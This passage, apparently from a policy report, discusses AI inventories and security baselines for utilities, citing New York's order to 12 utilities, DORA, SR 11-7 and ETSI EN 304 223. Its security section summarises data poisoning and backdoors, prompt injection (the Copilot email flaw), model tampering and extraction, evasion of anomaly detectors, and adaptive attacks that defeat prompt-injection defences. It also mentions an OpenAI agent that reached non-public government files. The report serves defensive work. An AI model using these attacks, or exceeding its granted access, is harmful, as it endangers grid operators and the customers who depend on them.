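The oversight line should worry the owner most, because six minutes for 40 settings leaves nine seconds each, too little to check a relay setting properly. An auditor who read only "an engineer approves all changes" would have missed this. The undisclosed model version is also a problem, but now that the gap is recorded, the utility can follow it up. An inspector who found the same gap at ten utilities could raise it with the supplier.

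A tool that drafts job advertisements would not need an entry this long. Its entry would only need to list its purpose, supplier, owner and data access, and confirm that it has no connection to operations. A small water company might then have one or two full entries and a page of short ones.

### What banks have learned

Bank supervisors asked for model inventories long before language models existed. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. It advised banks to keep information on models in use, in development or recently retired, and to make one party responsible for a list covering the whole firm. Each entry would state the model's purpose, restrictions, inputs and outputs, whether it was working properly, when the bank last updated it, and who had checked it.

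Two of those ideas are worth copying. A record of retired models lets a bank explain a decision it made with last year's version. SR 11-7 also suggested listing the other models that feed into each one. If the utility's maintenance agent used the load forecast to schedule repairs and the forecast became less accurate, the agent could book repairs for days when the grid needed the equipment. An inventory entry linking the two would help staff trace the cause.

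SR 11-7's reach was limited, however, because it defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits the load forecast exactly but is a poor fit for an assistant that writes advice. In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The longest experience with inventories is therefore with predictive models, which banks have used for decades.

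In its guidance on AI and cybersecurity, New York's financial regulator advises firms to identify every system that uses or relies on AI, including purchased products, to keep an inventory of these systems, and to protect first those that are critical to continuing operations, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The guidance added no new requirements. It addresses firms including banks, insurers and mortgage brokers, according to another law firm, Crowell & Moring.

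The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register that lists all their contracts for information and communication technology services, instead of their AI models. Supervisors collect these registers. For services that support a critical or important function, firms must also identify relevant subcontractors and record how easily they could replace the supplier and whether they have an exit plan.

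Collecting firms' registers lets supervisors see dependencies that no single firm can see. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities used the registers to designate 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, which brought those companies under direct European oversight. A similar register for AI could show, for example, that 40 battery owners rely on one model. DORA's register would not reliably show this, because its standard list of services has no category for AI. If a bank's software supplier added a language model to an existing product, the bank's entry could stay the same.

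Even well-staffed firms found it difficult to produce accurate registers. In a voluntary trial in 2024, 6.5% of the 947 registers that the authorities analysed passed all 116 data quality checks. About half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the mistakes were probably easy to fix. Still, the trial suggests that regulators may not get a usable inventory at the first attempt, especially from organisations without a bank's compliance department.

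### New York's order to 12 utilities

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened Case 26-M-0552. It ordered 12 electric, gas and water companies, including Con Edison, National Grid and Central Hudson, to report all their uses of AI within 60 days. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), the order requires "detailed and descriptive" reports on each system, its objective and the level of human oversight.

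The commission required a second filing by the same date, 16 November, unless its secretary granted an extension. In it, each utility had to disclose its policies and procedures for AI, including those on testing before use, human override, and data privacy. The commission said it would review these practices against the utilities' legal obligation to provide safe and reliable service. The inquiry therefore has a firmer basis than a request for information, because the commission already enforces that obligation.

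WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that utilities are using AI to inspect facilities, model outages and provide customer service, among other tasks. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, said that some uses might bring net benefits to New Yorkers but also carried risk. Dennis DiBari of the commission's staff described the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk for the commission to consider. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that regulators were concerned that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for infrastructure.

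The order and the officials' remarks differ on whether utilities must report again. According to Ampyx Cyber, the order requires only the two filings due within 60 days. At the session where the commission adopted it, DiBari called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose requiring updates as new uses emerged. Christian said utilities would file every six months, and WXXI News reported that the commission had voted to require semiannual reports. Remarks at a meeting do not normally bind a company, so the commission would probably need another order to enforce a second round of filings.

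The commission asked for all uses of AI, which avoided the early grid standards' mistake of letting utilities decide which systems mattered. The inquiry also covers local distribution networks. Because it is so broad, the responses will include both chatbots for billing questions and models that predict equipment failures, and staff will have to sort them.

A thin entry could also provide the three details the order names. A utility's entry for the maintenance agent might describe a tool that proposes work and settings, subject to an engineer's approval. That would be accurate, but it would omit the model version, the data sent to the supplier, the account's permissions and the nine seconds spent on each setting.

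National Grid said it would provide the inventory. By early December 2026, news coverage had not described what any of the 12 companies filed. The commission plans to use the companies' answers to decide what further regulation is needed.

New York's experience with public bodies suggests checking the filings for missing systems that outside organisations run, since these made up most of the reported gaps in the state's inventory. State law requires a yearly public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and agencies must submit their information at least 60 days before publication, according to the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*. News From The States, which covers state governments, found that the inventory omitted AI software that a subcontractor of the Office of Children and Family Services used to monitor and train caseworkers, as well as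 chatbots at seven or more county social services departments.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli recommended improvements in 2023 after auditing several New York City agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that his follow-up found the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, although it had adopted definitions, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office also found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 federal agencies that had reported AI uses.

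### Arizona and Connecticut

Arizona's proceeding began earlier and only requests information, without ordering an inventory. Lea Márquez Peterson, a member of the Arizona Corporation Commission, opened the docket on 24 March 2026 to examine utilities' use of AI, including in storm response and plant operations. Ampyx Cyber reports that Arizona Public Service, an electric utility, responded in April and that the commission scheduled a workshop for 21 October with four utilities, its own staff and the Electric Power Research Institute.

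The Arizona inquiry is at least partly about encouraging AI. In the newspaper opinion column *Marquez Peterson puts hot potato in ACC's lap*, Rappaport treats it as an attempt to make the grid more efficient. He predicts that utilities will resist because they earn a return of about 10% on approved spending and would lose income by building less, but he offers no evidence that they have resisted. His argument still matters to regulators, because a utility's account of its AI may reflect what it hopes to charge customers for as well as what it uses.

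In mid-October 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to investigate utilities' use of AI. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* lists their reasons as cybersecurity, data privacy, algorithmic errors and false information. According to Keller (2026), the petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource, which own utilities in the state, about adopting AI tools.

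The petitioners want details of each system, the level of human oversight and the rules that govern its use, much as in New York. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they also ask about metering, maintenance technology in power plants, and outside vendors. The question about vendors could cover systems like the maintenance agent, which a utility might otherwise regard as the supplier's. The petition places no duty on a utility unless the authority acts on it.

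Avangrid also owns New York State Electric & Gas, one of the 12 companies in the New York case. If each state designed its own form, Avangrid would have to describe the same products in different ways. A common set of fields would save it work and let the two regulators compare answers.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists the components inside one of the systems in an operator's inventory. Software suppliers have produced bills of materials for years so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product. An AI bill of materials for the alarm assistant might name the language model and its version, any further training by the supplier and the data used for it, and the software that searches the utility's manuals.

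With that list, the utility could have answered the Friday afternoon question in minutes.

Technical formats for AI inventories already exist. CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, has supported machine-learning models since 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX format added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. Computers can search files in either format. Adoption is harder to judge, and a file can be valid even if most of its fields are empty.

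Legal requirements have developed more slowly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will require manufacturers of digital products to prepare a software bill of materials. The bill must list at least the product's top-level software components, but the Act does not specifically require it to include training datasets, and manufacturers do not have to publish it. The technical documents required for high-risk systems under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act contain some of the same information, but suppliers prepare them mainly for authorities. In the United States, NIST's concept note gives an AI bill of materials as an example of good practice but imposes no requirements.

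Suppliers may be unwilling or unable to list their datasets. A list may reveal trade secrets or invite copyright claims, and a supplier that rents its language model from a large developer may not know what the developer trained it on. A baseline could reasonably start with the model's name, version and developer, which are easy to provide and enough to answer the most urgent questions. Even with a full bill of materials, the utility would not know whether the assistant ranks alarms correctly, since two products with the same components can behave very differently.

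### Unapproved use by staff

The best evidence on unapproved AI in critical operations comes from Australia. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at 26 of the organisations reported "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use outside the organisation's controls. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

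Some participants estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used unapproved AI tools. Those figures are guesses, because nobody can count hidden use, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks instead of drawing a random sample. The evidence that almost every organisation had some unapproved use is much stronger, because managers have little reason to invent a failure of their own controls, and one participant admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

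Most of the use consisted of people typing questions into public chatbots and reading the answers. The interviews produced no evidence of unapproved agents or of use in safety-critical functions, and no participant's organisation had suffered a major incident from this use. However, the users included administrators with elevated permissions, whose questions could easily contain network details. An engineer who pasted details of a relay fault into a public chatbot at home would leave no record at the utility, even if the answer influenced the setting the engineer entered the next day.

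Blocking unapproved AI tools apparently worked at one organisation, but it cannot prevent their use on personal phones. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that unapproved use continued after employers introduced official alternatives. Punishing staff who admit to such use would make the inventory less complete. An operator could instead give staff a period to declare the tools they use without penalty, then approve some, block others and record the decisions. Listing each public chatbot once, with its permitted uses, is more realistic than recording every conversation.

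### Purchased products and later changes

Staff can also use AI without knowing it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify AI features inside existing products as one of the main ways security weakens. Asking about AI when signing a contract will not reveal features added in later updates.

The utility could find some of these cases by comparing the inventory each quarter with its software invoices, lists of active accounts and connections to outside AI services. Any account missing from the inventory would need an explanation, as in the grid's quarterly access check. This comparison would not reveal an AI feature that runs entirely inside a supplier's product, where only the supplier can say what has changed.

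An accurate entry can also go out of date. Ampyx Cyber notes that an inventory filed in November may describe a system correctly that day but not what it does a month later. Even OpenAI took about eight weeks to learn that one of its own agents had gained access to non-public Australian government files, and a utility usually sees less of a supplier's agent than the developer would. An agent's entry therefore records what the operator has permitted and tested, and the operator needs monitoring to find out what the agent actually does.

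### Which changes should trigger an update

New York already sets rules for when another kind of record must be updated. Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must review their analysis of cyber weaknesses at least once a year and within 30 days of a major infrastructure change, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*. A baseline for AI could set deadlines according to what changed, because 30 days is reasonable after a company builds a pumping station but too long after an agent gains the power to alter relays.

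| Change | Deadline for updating the entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New permission, tool or connection to OT | Before the change | The system may need a higher impact category |
| New purpose or group of users | Before the change | Earlier tests may not cover it |
| New model or model version | Before the change, or within one working day of learning of it | Behaviour may alter without any visible change |
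| New source of data | Before the change | The data may be unreliable or open to tampering |
| Less human review, such as larger batches | Before the change | More errors may get through |
| Incident, failed test or failed fallback exercise | Within one week | Other staff may be relying on the old entry |
| New owner, supplier or subcontractor | Within 30 days | Contact details and responsibilities change |

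If every small patch required a new entry, staff would soon copy the old text and change the date, and the inventory would only look current. The hardest trigger for an update to enforce is a reduction in human review, because it may happen gradually. Engineers at the utility came to spend nine seconds on each setting without anyone deciding that they should. An operator could catch this by measuring review times and acceptance rates at each quarterly check.

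### The security risk of a central list

A good inventory would be useful to an attacker. The entry for the maintenance agent shows which supplier to break into, which account leads to the approval queue, and how little time the engineer spends on each batch. A regulator's collection of such entries would be even more useful, because it could show which supplier's product would give access to a dozen utilities at once.

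New York's law on state agencies lets the office that publishes the inventory withhold certain information if it decides that disclosure would cause harm, according to Counsel Stack's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*. The state's public records law also lets companies ask agencies to keep critical infrastructure information confidential. But confidentiality prevents customers and researchers from checking an inventory for omissions. An outside reader was the one who could point to the missing chatbots and the subcontractor's software.

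Attackers can find out which AI systems a utility uses even if it keeps no inventory. Suppliers often name their customers in advertisements, and an intruder inside the utility's network can search for the systems. Without an inventory, the utility would probably know less about its own systems than the intruder did. The stronger objection to an inventory is that it could put every detail in one place, but a baseline can avoid this.

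The operator could keep the full entry under the same protections as its network diagrams and show it to inspectors on site. The regulator would hold a shorter record with the system's purpose, impact category, supplier, model and version, which is enough to find a model that many utilities share. It would not need account names, network paths or review times. The public could see how many systems each utility uses and for what general purposes. The regulator's record would still be a target for attackers because it would show which suppliers each utility uses, so the regulator should have to protect it at least as well as the utilities protect theirs.

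## Security requirements for AI systems

An attacker could influence what the fictional utility's maintenance agent proposes even if the utility patched every server, protected the agent's account with a strong password and passed a grid security audit. Ordinary security controls mostly restrict who can reach a computer and which programs it can run. But an AI model's output also depends on its training data and the documents it reads, which often arrive through channels the utility has approved.

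*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft by NIST and the research organisation MITRE (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), notes that weaknesses in AI systems tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those in other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be nothing to patch.

### What attackers can do to an AI system

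In a data poisoning attack, an attacker could add falsified meter readings from last winter to the training data for a utility's forecasting model, causing it to predict too little demand on cold evenings. An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may pass standard tests because the test data do not contain the trigger.

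Poisoning a language model may take surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of various sizes on text that included planted documents. About 250 of these were enough to create a backdoor in every size they tried, although the largest model learned from far more clean text than the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that planting a subtle and dangerous behaviour would be as easy.

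Prompt injection affects systems that contain a language model. The model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who can add a sentence to an incident ticket may therefore be able to instruct a utility's alarm assistant. In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and the assistant could send out internal data when the employee later asked it an ordinary question. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

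Attackers can also tamper with a finished model. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered a freely available language model so that it named the wrong person as the first on the Moon. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a developer's name with one letter missing. The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a common benchmark, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would not have noticed the change.

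An attacker can steal a model or the information inside it. An attacker who cannot copy the model's file may be able to send the model thousands of questions and train an imitation on its answers. According to Thapa and colleagues, the attacker can then use the imitation to rehearse ways of deceiving the original. Language models also memorise some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of the passages contained names and telephone numbers. If a supplier trained an assistant on a utility's network descriptions, an attacker might recover parts of them through repeated questioning.

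### Experiments on water and power systems

Most of the experiments in industrial settings concern another type of attack, in which an intruder feeds false readings to a model already in use. The usual target is an anomaly detector, a model that learns how a plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when the readings look wrong.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on anomaly detectors in water distribution. On one dataset, from a test facility in Singapore, a detector monitoring 82 sensor and control signals had a recall of 0.68, meaning it flagged 68% of the moments when an attack was under way. When the researchers altered just four of the signals to hide the attacks, recall fell to 0.12.

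A cruder attack, replaying old, normal readings, set off more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals, because the replayed values did not match the untouched ones. Detectors like this one can therefore still stop a careless intruder. The researchers also ran their attacks in real time on an industrial test facility, which makes the result more convincing than one from recorded data alone.

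Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues reached a similar result for water treatment in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They assumed an intruder was already sabotaging a plant and wanted to keep the detector from raising an alarm. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, the intruder had to control an average of 2.87 of them to hide an attack. In a harder version with 26 signals, including the on-off states of devices such as pumps, the average was 3.74.

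In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Anthi, Williams and colleagues trained two common types of classifier to recognise attacks in power system data. Slightly altered inputs reduced the classifiers' performance by 16 and 20 percentage points. Both improved after the researchers retrained them with altered examples, a defence known as adversarial training, but an intruder might use a type of alteration that the retraining did not cover.

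In all three experiments, the attacker could already change the model's input data. This normally requires breaking into the network first, so keeping intruders out remains the most useful defence. But a utility should not count an AI detector as a full second layer of protection, because a skilled intruder who defeats the first layer may be able to stop the detector from raising an alarm.

Attackers can exploit retraining. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) examines detectors that their owners regularly update with new plant data. By falsifying sensor signals during those updates, the researchers taught the detectors to ignore later attacks. This is a problem for the utility's forecasting model because retraining is the usual remedy for drift. The utility could test each new version on a fixed set of old, trusted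 data before using it, although that set would gradually become less useful as actual demand changed.

### Defences a baseline can require

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. It limits the damage when an attack succeeds, which matters for AI because some attacks probably will. If an attacker used a hidden instruction to take over the maintenance agent, the agent could fill the approval queue with bad relay settings but could not approve them. NIST's (2026) outline of security controls for predictive AI applies the principle to AI agents as well as people and suggests giving each automated service its own identity instead of a shared account. Separate identities would also resolve some of the confusion FERC's auditors found over how utilities manage AI tools' access.

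Separating an AI system from control networks keeps it away from equipment if it is compromised. The utility can send copies of its readings to the agent through a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction. Approved settings still have to reach the relays, and that path needs the most protection. The separate program that loads settings onto relays could reject any value outside limits that engineers have fixed in advance. This would catch an absurd value regardless of why the agent proposed it, but not a wrong value within the limits.

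Checks on a model's origin can reveal tampering. A developer can calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from a model file and publish the hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A buyer of Mithril's altered model could have detected the tampering by comparing its hash with one from the original developer. The comparison cannot show whether the original was safe, however, and a utility that uses a model on a supplier's servers has no file to check.

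Training data are harder to verify because they come from many places and may change daily. A developer can at least record where each item came from and when. If researchers later find that a website was poisoned in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site before or after then.

Input and output monitoring looks for suspicious material going into a system and unusual results coming out. Some checks need no AI. In a water network, for example, the flow into a tank should equal the flow out plus the change in the tank's contents, so a reading that breaks this rule is faulty or falsified. Filters for hidden instructions are less reliable and can overwhelm staff. If an AI agent read 5,000 documents a day and a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 50 false alarms every day.

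Tamper-evident logs let investigators trust the record of what happened. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. An intruder who controlled the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the utility should send a copy to a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change. A useful entry for an AI system would record the model version, the documents the system consulted, its answer and what the person did with that answer. There is little official guidance on the details. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still planning to examine how logging should change for AI.

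Suppliers can patch the software around a model as normal, but they usually can't make a small repair to the model itself. They replace or retrain it instead, and either step can change answers unrelated to the flaw. NIST's outline warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive system's behaviour. If a baseline set a deadline for security updates, it would therefore have to leave time for testing.

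Secure retirement means closing a system's accounts and connections and deleting its data when the operator stops using it. An intruder can exploit an agent's forgotten account just as they could a former employee's. The supplier keeps 90 days of readings, according to the inventory entry, and the utility must also arrange for their deletion. The utility should not delete everything at once, because investigators may later need the logs and a record of the retired version.

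### The European standard EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) includes most of these defences. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Like the British code, it has 13 principles, grouped into five phases.

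| Phase | Principles | Example for the fictional utility |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1: raise awareness of threats; 2: design for security; 3: evaluate threats and manage risks; 4: enable human responsibility | Limit the maintenance agent's permissions on other systems |
| Development | 5: identify, track and protect assets; 6: secure the infrastructure; 7: secure the supply chain; 8: document data, models and prompts; 9: test and evaluate | Check the alarm assistant's model against the developer's hash |
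| Deployment | 10: communicate with users and others affected | Tell control-room staff how the assistant is likely to fail |
| Maintenance | 11: provide updates and patches; 12: monitor behaviour | Log the agent's actions and look for gradual changes |
| End of life | 13: dispose of data and models properly | Delete the data and settings of a retired system |

Each principle contains numbered provisions that specify who must act. Under Provision 5.4.2-1, "System Operators shall log system and user actions" for purposes that include investigating incidents. "System Operator" is ETSI's term for an organisation that deploys an AI system, so it covers both the utility and a company that deploys AI for others under contract. The provision does not make clear whether the utility or the maintenance agent's supplier must keep the logs. It also does not specify how long to keep them or require protection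 against tampering.

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators are required to keep logs but only recommended to analyse them for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, so a utility could meet the logging requirement without ever reading its alarm assistant's logs. Using independent security testers and being able to restore a system to a known good state are also only recommendations. Developers are likewise only recommended to repeat security tests after a major update and to help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering a preview, although these two measures would help most when a supplier replaces a model overnight.

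EN 304 223 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, but lets them take account of cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". A regulator that adopted the standard as a mandatory minimum would need to remove this wording, as FERC did in 2008 with "reasonable business judgment" in the standards for the electric grid. The regulator would probably also want to turn some of the recommendations into requirements.

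The standard has strengths as a starting point. It assigns separate duties to developers, operators and those who control the data, and a small company can read its requirements in an hour. ETSI has also produced guidance on assessing whether a system conforms. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations approved the text by vote, so it has broader backing than the British code on which ETSI based it.

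### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53 for AI instead of writing a separate AI standard. The framework lists the results a security programme should achieve, such as knowing what equipment an organisation has. SP 800-53 is a much longer catalogue of specific controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily.

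The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues, numbered IR 8596, applies the first of these to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives power grids that use AI to balance loads as an example of systems to secure. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, its tables list considerations for each area and propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each result in the framework. These could help the utility decide what to do first, but they would not show an inspector whether it had done enough. The profile does not cover errors that involve no attacker.

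NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. It held three further working sessions in April and May and had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. But NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page under its new name, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and no later draft.

The second project is producing control overlays, which adjust the SP 800-53 catalogue for a particular use. The January 2026 outline covers predictive AI, and one of its two examples resembles the fictional maintenance agent. In that example, a model analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures and automatically creates work orders. The organisation then updates the model based on what needed repair.

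NIST assumes that organisations already meet its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. The outline discusses 11 controls as examples, five from that set and six that would be added to it. One addition is meant to prevent attackers from extracting information about a model or its training data. Another covers quality measures, and NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails the measures they have set.

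NIST puts nearly all the advice about AI in its overlays in the explanatory discussion that accompanies each control. None of the 11 examples changes the wording of the control, and only one fills in a setting that the catalogue leaves open, which requires vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to a model and at regular intervals. Operators therefore do not have to learn a new set of rules, and an auditor who knows the catalogue can begin at once. However, the auditor could approve a utility that met the old wording but ignored the new discussion. A regulator adopting the overlays would have to decide which parts of the discussion were compulsory.

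NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory and predictive AI volumes by the end of June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline. Volumes on generative AI, developers and agents are due later, and NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. For now, the utility has no NIST overlay for its alarm assistant or any agent, the two kinds of system most exposed to prompt injection.

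### Which defences suit working plants

Many published defences suit laboratories better than working infrastructure. In an August 2026 review for CSIRO, Thapa and colleagues examined 226 sources and found that AI security research often assumes that models can be inspected, tests can be repeated and researchers are free to experiment. Operators, by contrast, have old equipment, products whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret, services that must run all the time and few opportunities for testing. The review includes no experiments of its own, and its evidence is uneven, with 157 sources on what AI lets attackers and defenders do and only 23 on how failures spread between systems.

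The researchers propose five criteria for judging whether a defence would be useful in practice.

| Criterion | What an operator would need |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | A fast route from the first sign of trouble to a safe state, including the human steps |
| Explainability | Information that helps staff decide whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation |
| Resistance to attack | Safe behaviour when an attacker combines several methods |
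| Supply-chain protection | Proof of where components came from and a way to go back to an earlier version |
| Incident response | Plans that cover models, prompts and permissions as well as computers |

The first criterion is the most useful addition to a baseline because researchers usually report how accurately or quickly a detector works, rather than how long staff take to respond. If a monitor caught the maintenance agent's misbehavior within one second, but staff took 20 minutes to find somebody with authority to disconnect it, the agent would have 20 minutes to do damage. The owner named in the agent's inventory entry can suspend it without anyone else's approval, which costs almost nothing and could save more time than a better detector.

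Old equipment cannot support defences that have to run on it. A relay from the 1990s, for example, probably cannot verify a hash or keep a detailed log. Restrictions on the AI agent's account, a separated network and limits in the program that loads the relay's settings can still help protect it, because these work outside the relay.

Filters can be too slow for real-time operations. A maintenance agent can wait several seconds while a filter examines a manual, since nobody needs a relay setting that quickly. But a relay often has to detect a fault and disconnect a line in a fraction of a second. If an AI model ever made that decision, a second model would have no time to check it, so its protection would have to come from simple, fixed limits built into the device.

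Frequent updates are difficult because some equipment can be out of service only a few days a year, while the model behind a hosted agent may change every month. Running the AI on separate computers lets the utility update or remove it without switching off a line. The utility should also keep the previous version ready, if the supplier allows this, because it might otherwise have to wait for a fix after a bad update.

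Operators cannot use some of the strongest technical defences on products whose workings are secret. Anthi and colleagues improved their classifiers by retraining them, but a utility that buys a detector usually cannot retrain it or examine how it works. Thapa and colleagues also doubt that operators can readily use defences that need large amounts of labelled data, intrusive tests or aggressive automatic intervention. A filter that shut down the alarm assistant during a storm because of a false positive would itself be a hazard.

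For actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, the review recommends limiting what the AI can do and making its actions visible and reversible. The advice is sensible and works with nearly all old equipment. Following it gives up some of the benefit of AI, because a system that must wait for permission responds more slowly than one that acts alone. The review does not measure this loss, and it offers its criteria as aids to judgement, not as a complete set of rules for compliance.

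### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can check some security requirements in an afternoon. For others, even a year of testing would give no definite answer.

| Requirement | How an auditor could test it | Clear pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use a copy of the agent's account to attempt forbidden actions | Yes |
| Separation from control networks | Inspect the network rules and attempt a connection from the AI system's side | Yes |
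| Untampered model | Compare the file's hash with the developer's | Yes, if the operator holds the file |
| Tamper-evident logs | Alter a copy of one entry and see whether the check fails | Yes |
| Software patches | Compare installed versions with the supplier's list | Yes |
| Secure retirement | Look for active accounts and remaining data | Only for the operator's own systems |
| Input and output monitoring | Plant known bad examples and count how many it catches | Only for those examples |
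| Unpoisoned training data | Review records of where the data came from | No |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Commission attacks by skilled testers | No |

Prompt injection is difficult to defend against because attackers adapt to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks on language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer defences may be better, but a low success rate for older attacks is weak evidence that they are.

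A percentage makes a poor pass mark because an attacker can try many times. Suppose testers try 300 injections against the alarm assistant and all of them fail. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be about 1%, even if real attackers use the same methods as the testers. An attacker can plant 100 sentences in documents with very little effort, and at 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

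Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. ETSI also cautions that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls.

A baseline standard could require tests by independent specialists, a written record of every successful attack and a new test whenever the model changes. An inspector can confirm that a utility did these things and fixed what the testers found. The standard should not accept a good test result as grounds for giving the model wider permissions, because a later attack might still succeed.

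A security standard could limit the damage that a successful attack is able to do. To test a utility's AI maintenance agent, for example, a tester would assume that an attacker had complete control of the agent, log in with its account and try to change a relay setting. The utility would pass if no change reached the equipment without an engineer's approval. This test requires no knowledge of the model and remains valid after a model update, provided the agent's permissions stay the same.

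The alarm assistant would pass such a test, since its account can change only the order of a list. But a hidden instruction could still make it move the warning about an overheating transformer to the bottom. Restricting its account further would not help, because ranking alarms is its job. The utility would need a separate way to bring the most dangerous alarms to the staff's attention.

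## Safety requirements: testing, limits on authority and manual fallback

The fictional utility's alarm assistant could also bury the transformer warning without an attack. Safety requirements are based on the assumption that an AI system will sometimes be wrong, and they are meant to keep its mistakes from affecting equipment or customers.

### The principles of December 2025

The four principles that CISA and its partner agencies published for AI in operational technology (OT) cover errors as well as attacks.

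"Understand AI" is largely about people. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its output. Operators should train staff, write procedures for working with AI, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what during the system's life.

"Consider AI use in the OT domain" begins with whether the operator needs AI, since an established technology may do the job with less risk. An operator that still wants AI should press its supplier to disclose any sign that the product can give improper advice and to let the operator switch AI features off. It should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. CISA wants operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved.

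Under "Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks", the operator assigns responsibilities, brings senior leaders and engineers into decisions, and tests the system in stages. The operator also sets performance thresholds below which it returns to a non-AI system.

"Embed oversight and failsafe practices" recommends that the operator log the AI's inputs and outputs, learn when its results are unreliable and define safe limits for the equipment. The operator should then add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to existing safety procedures and incident plans.

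The principles contain almost no numbers. CISA's fictional case about generator maintenance, for example, requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" but gives no rate. A single national figure would be hard to justify, because a tolerable error rate depends on how many alarms a control room receives and how quickly its equipment can fail. But a baseline could require each operator to write down its own figure before installation. An inspector could then compare the results with that figure, and the operator could not relax its standard after a bad month.

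### Three levels of authority

How much evidence an operator needs depends on what the AI may do.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example at the utility | Evidence a baseline could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
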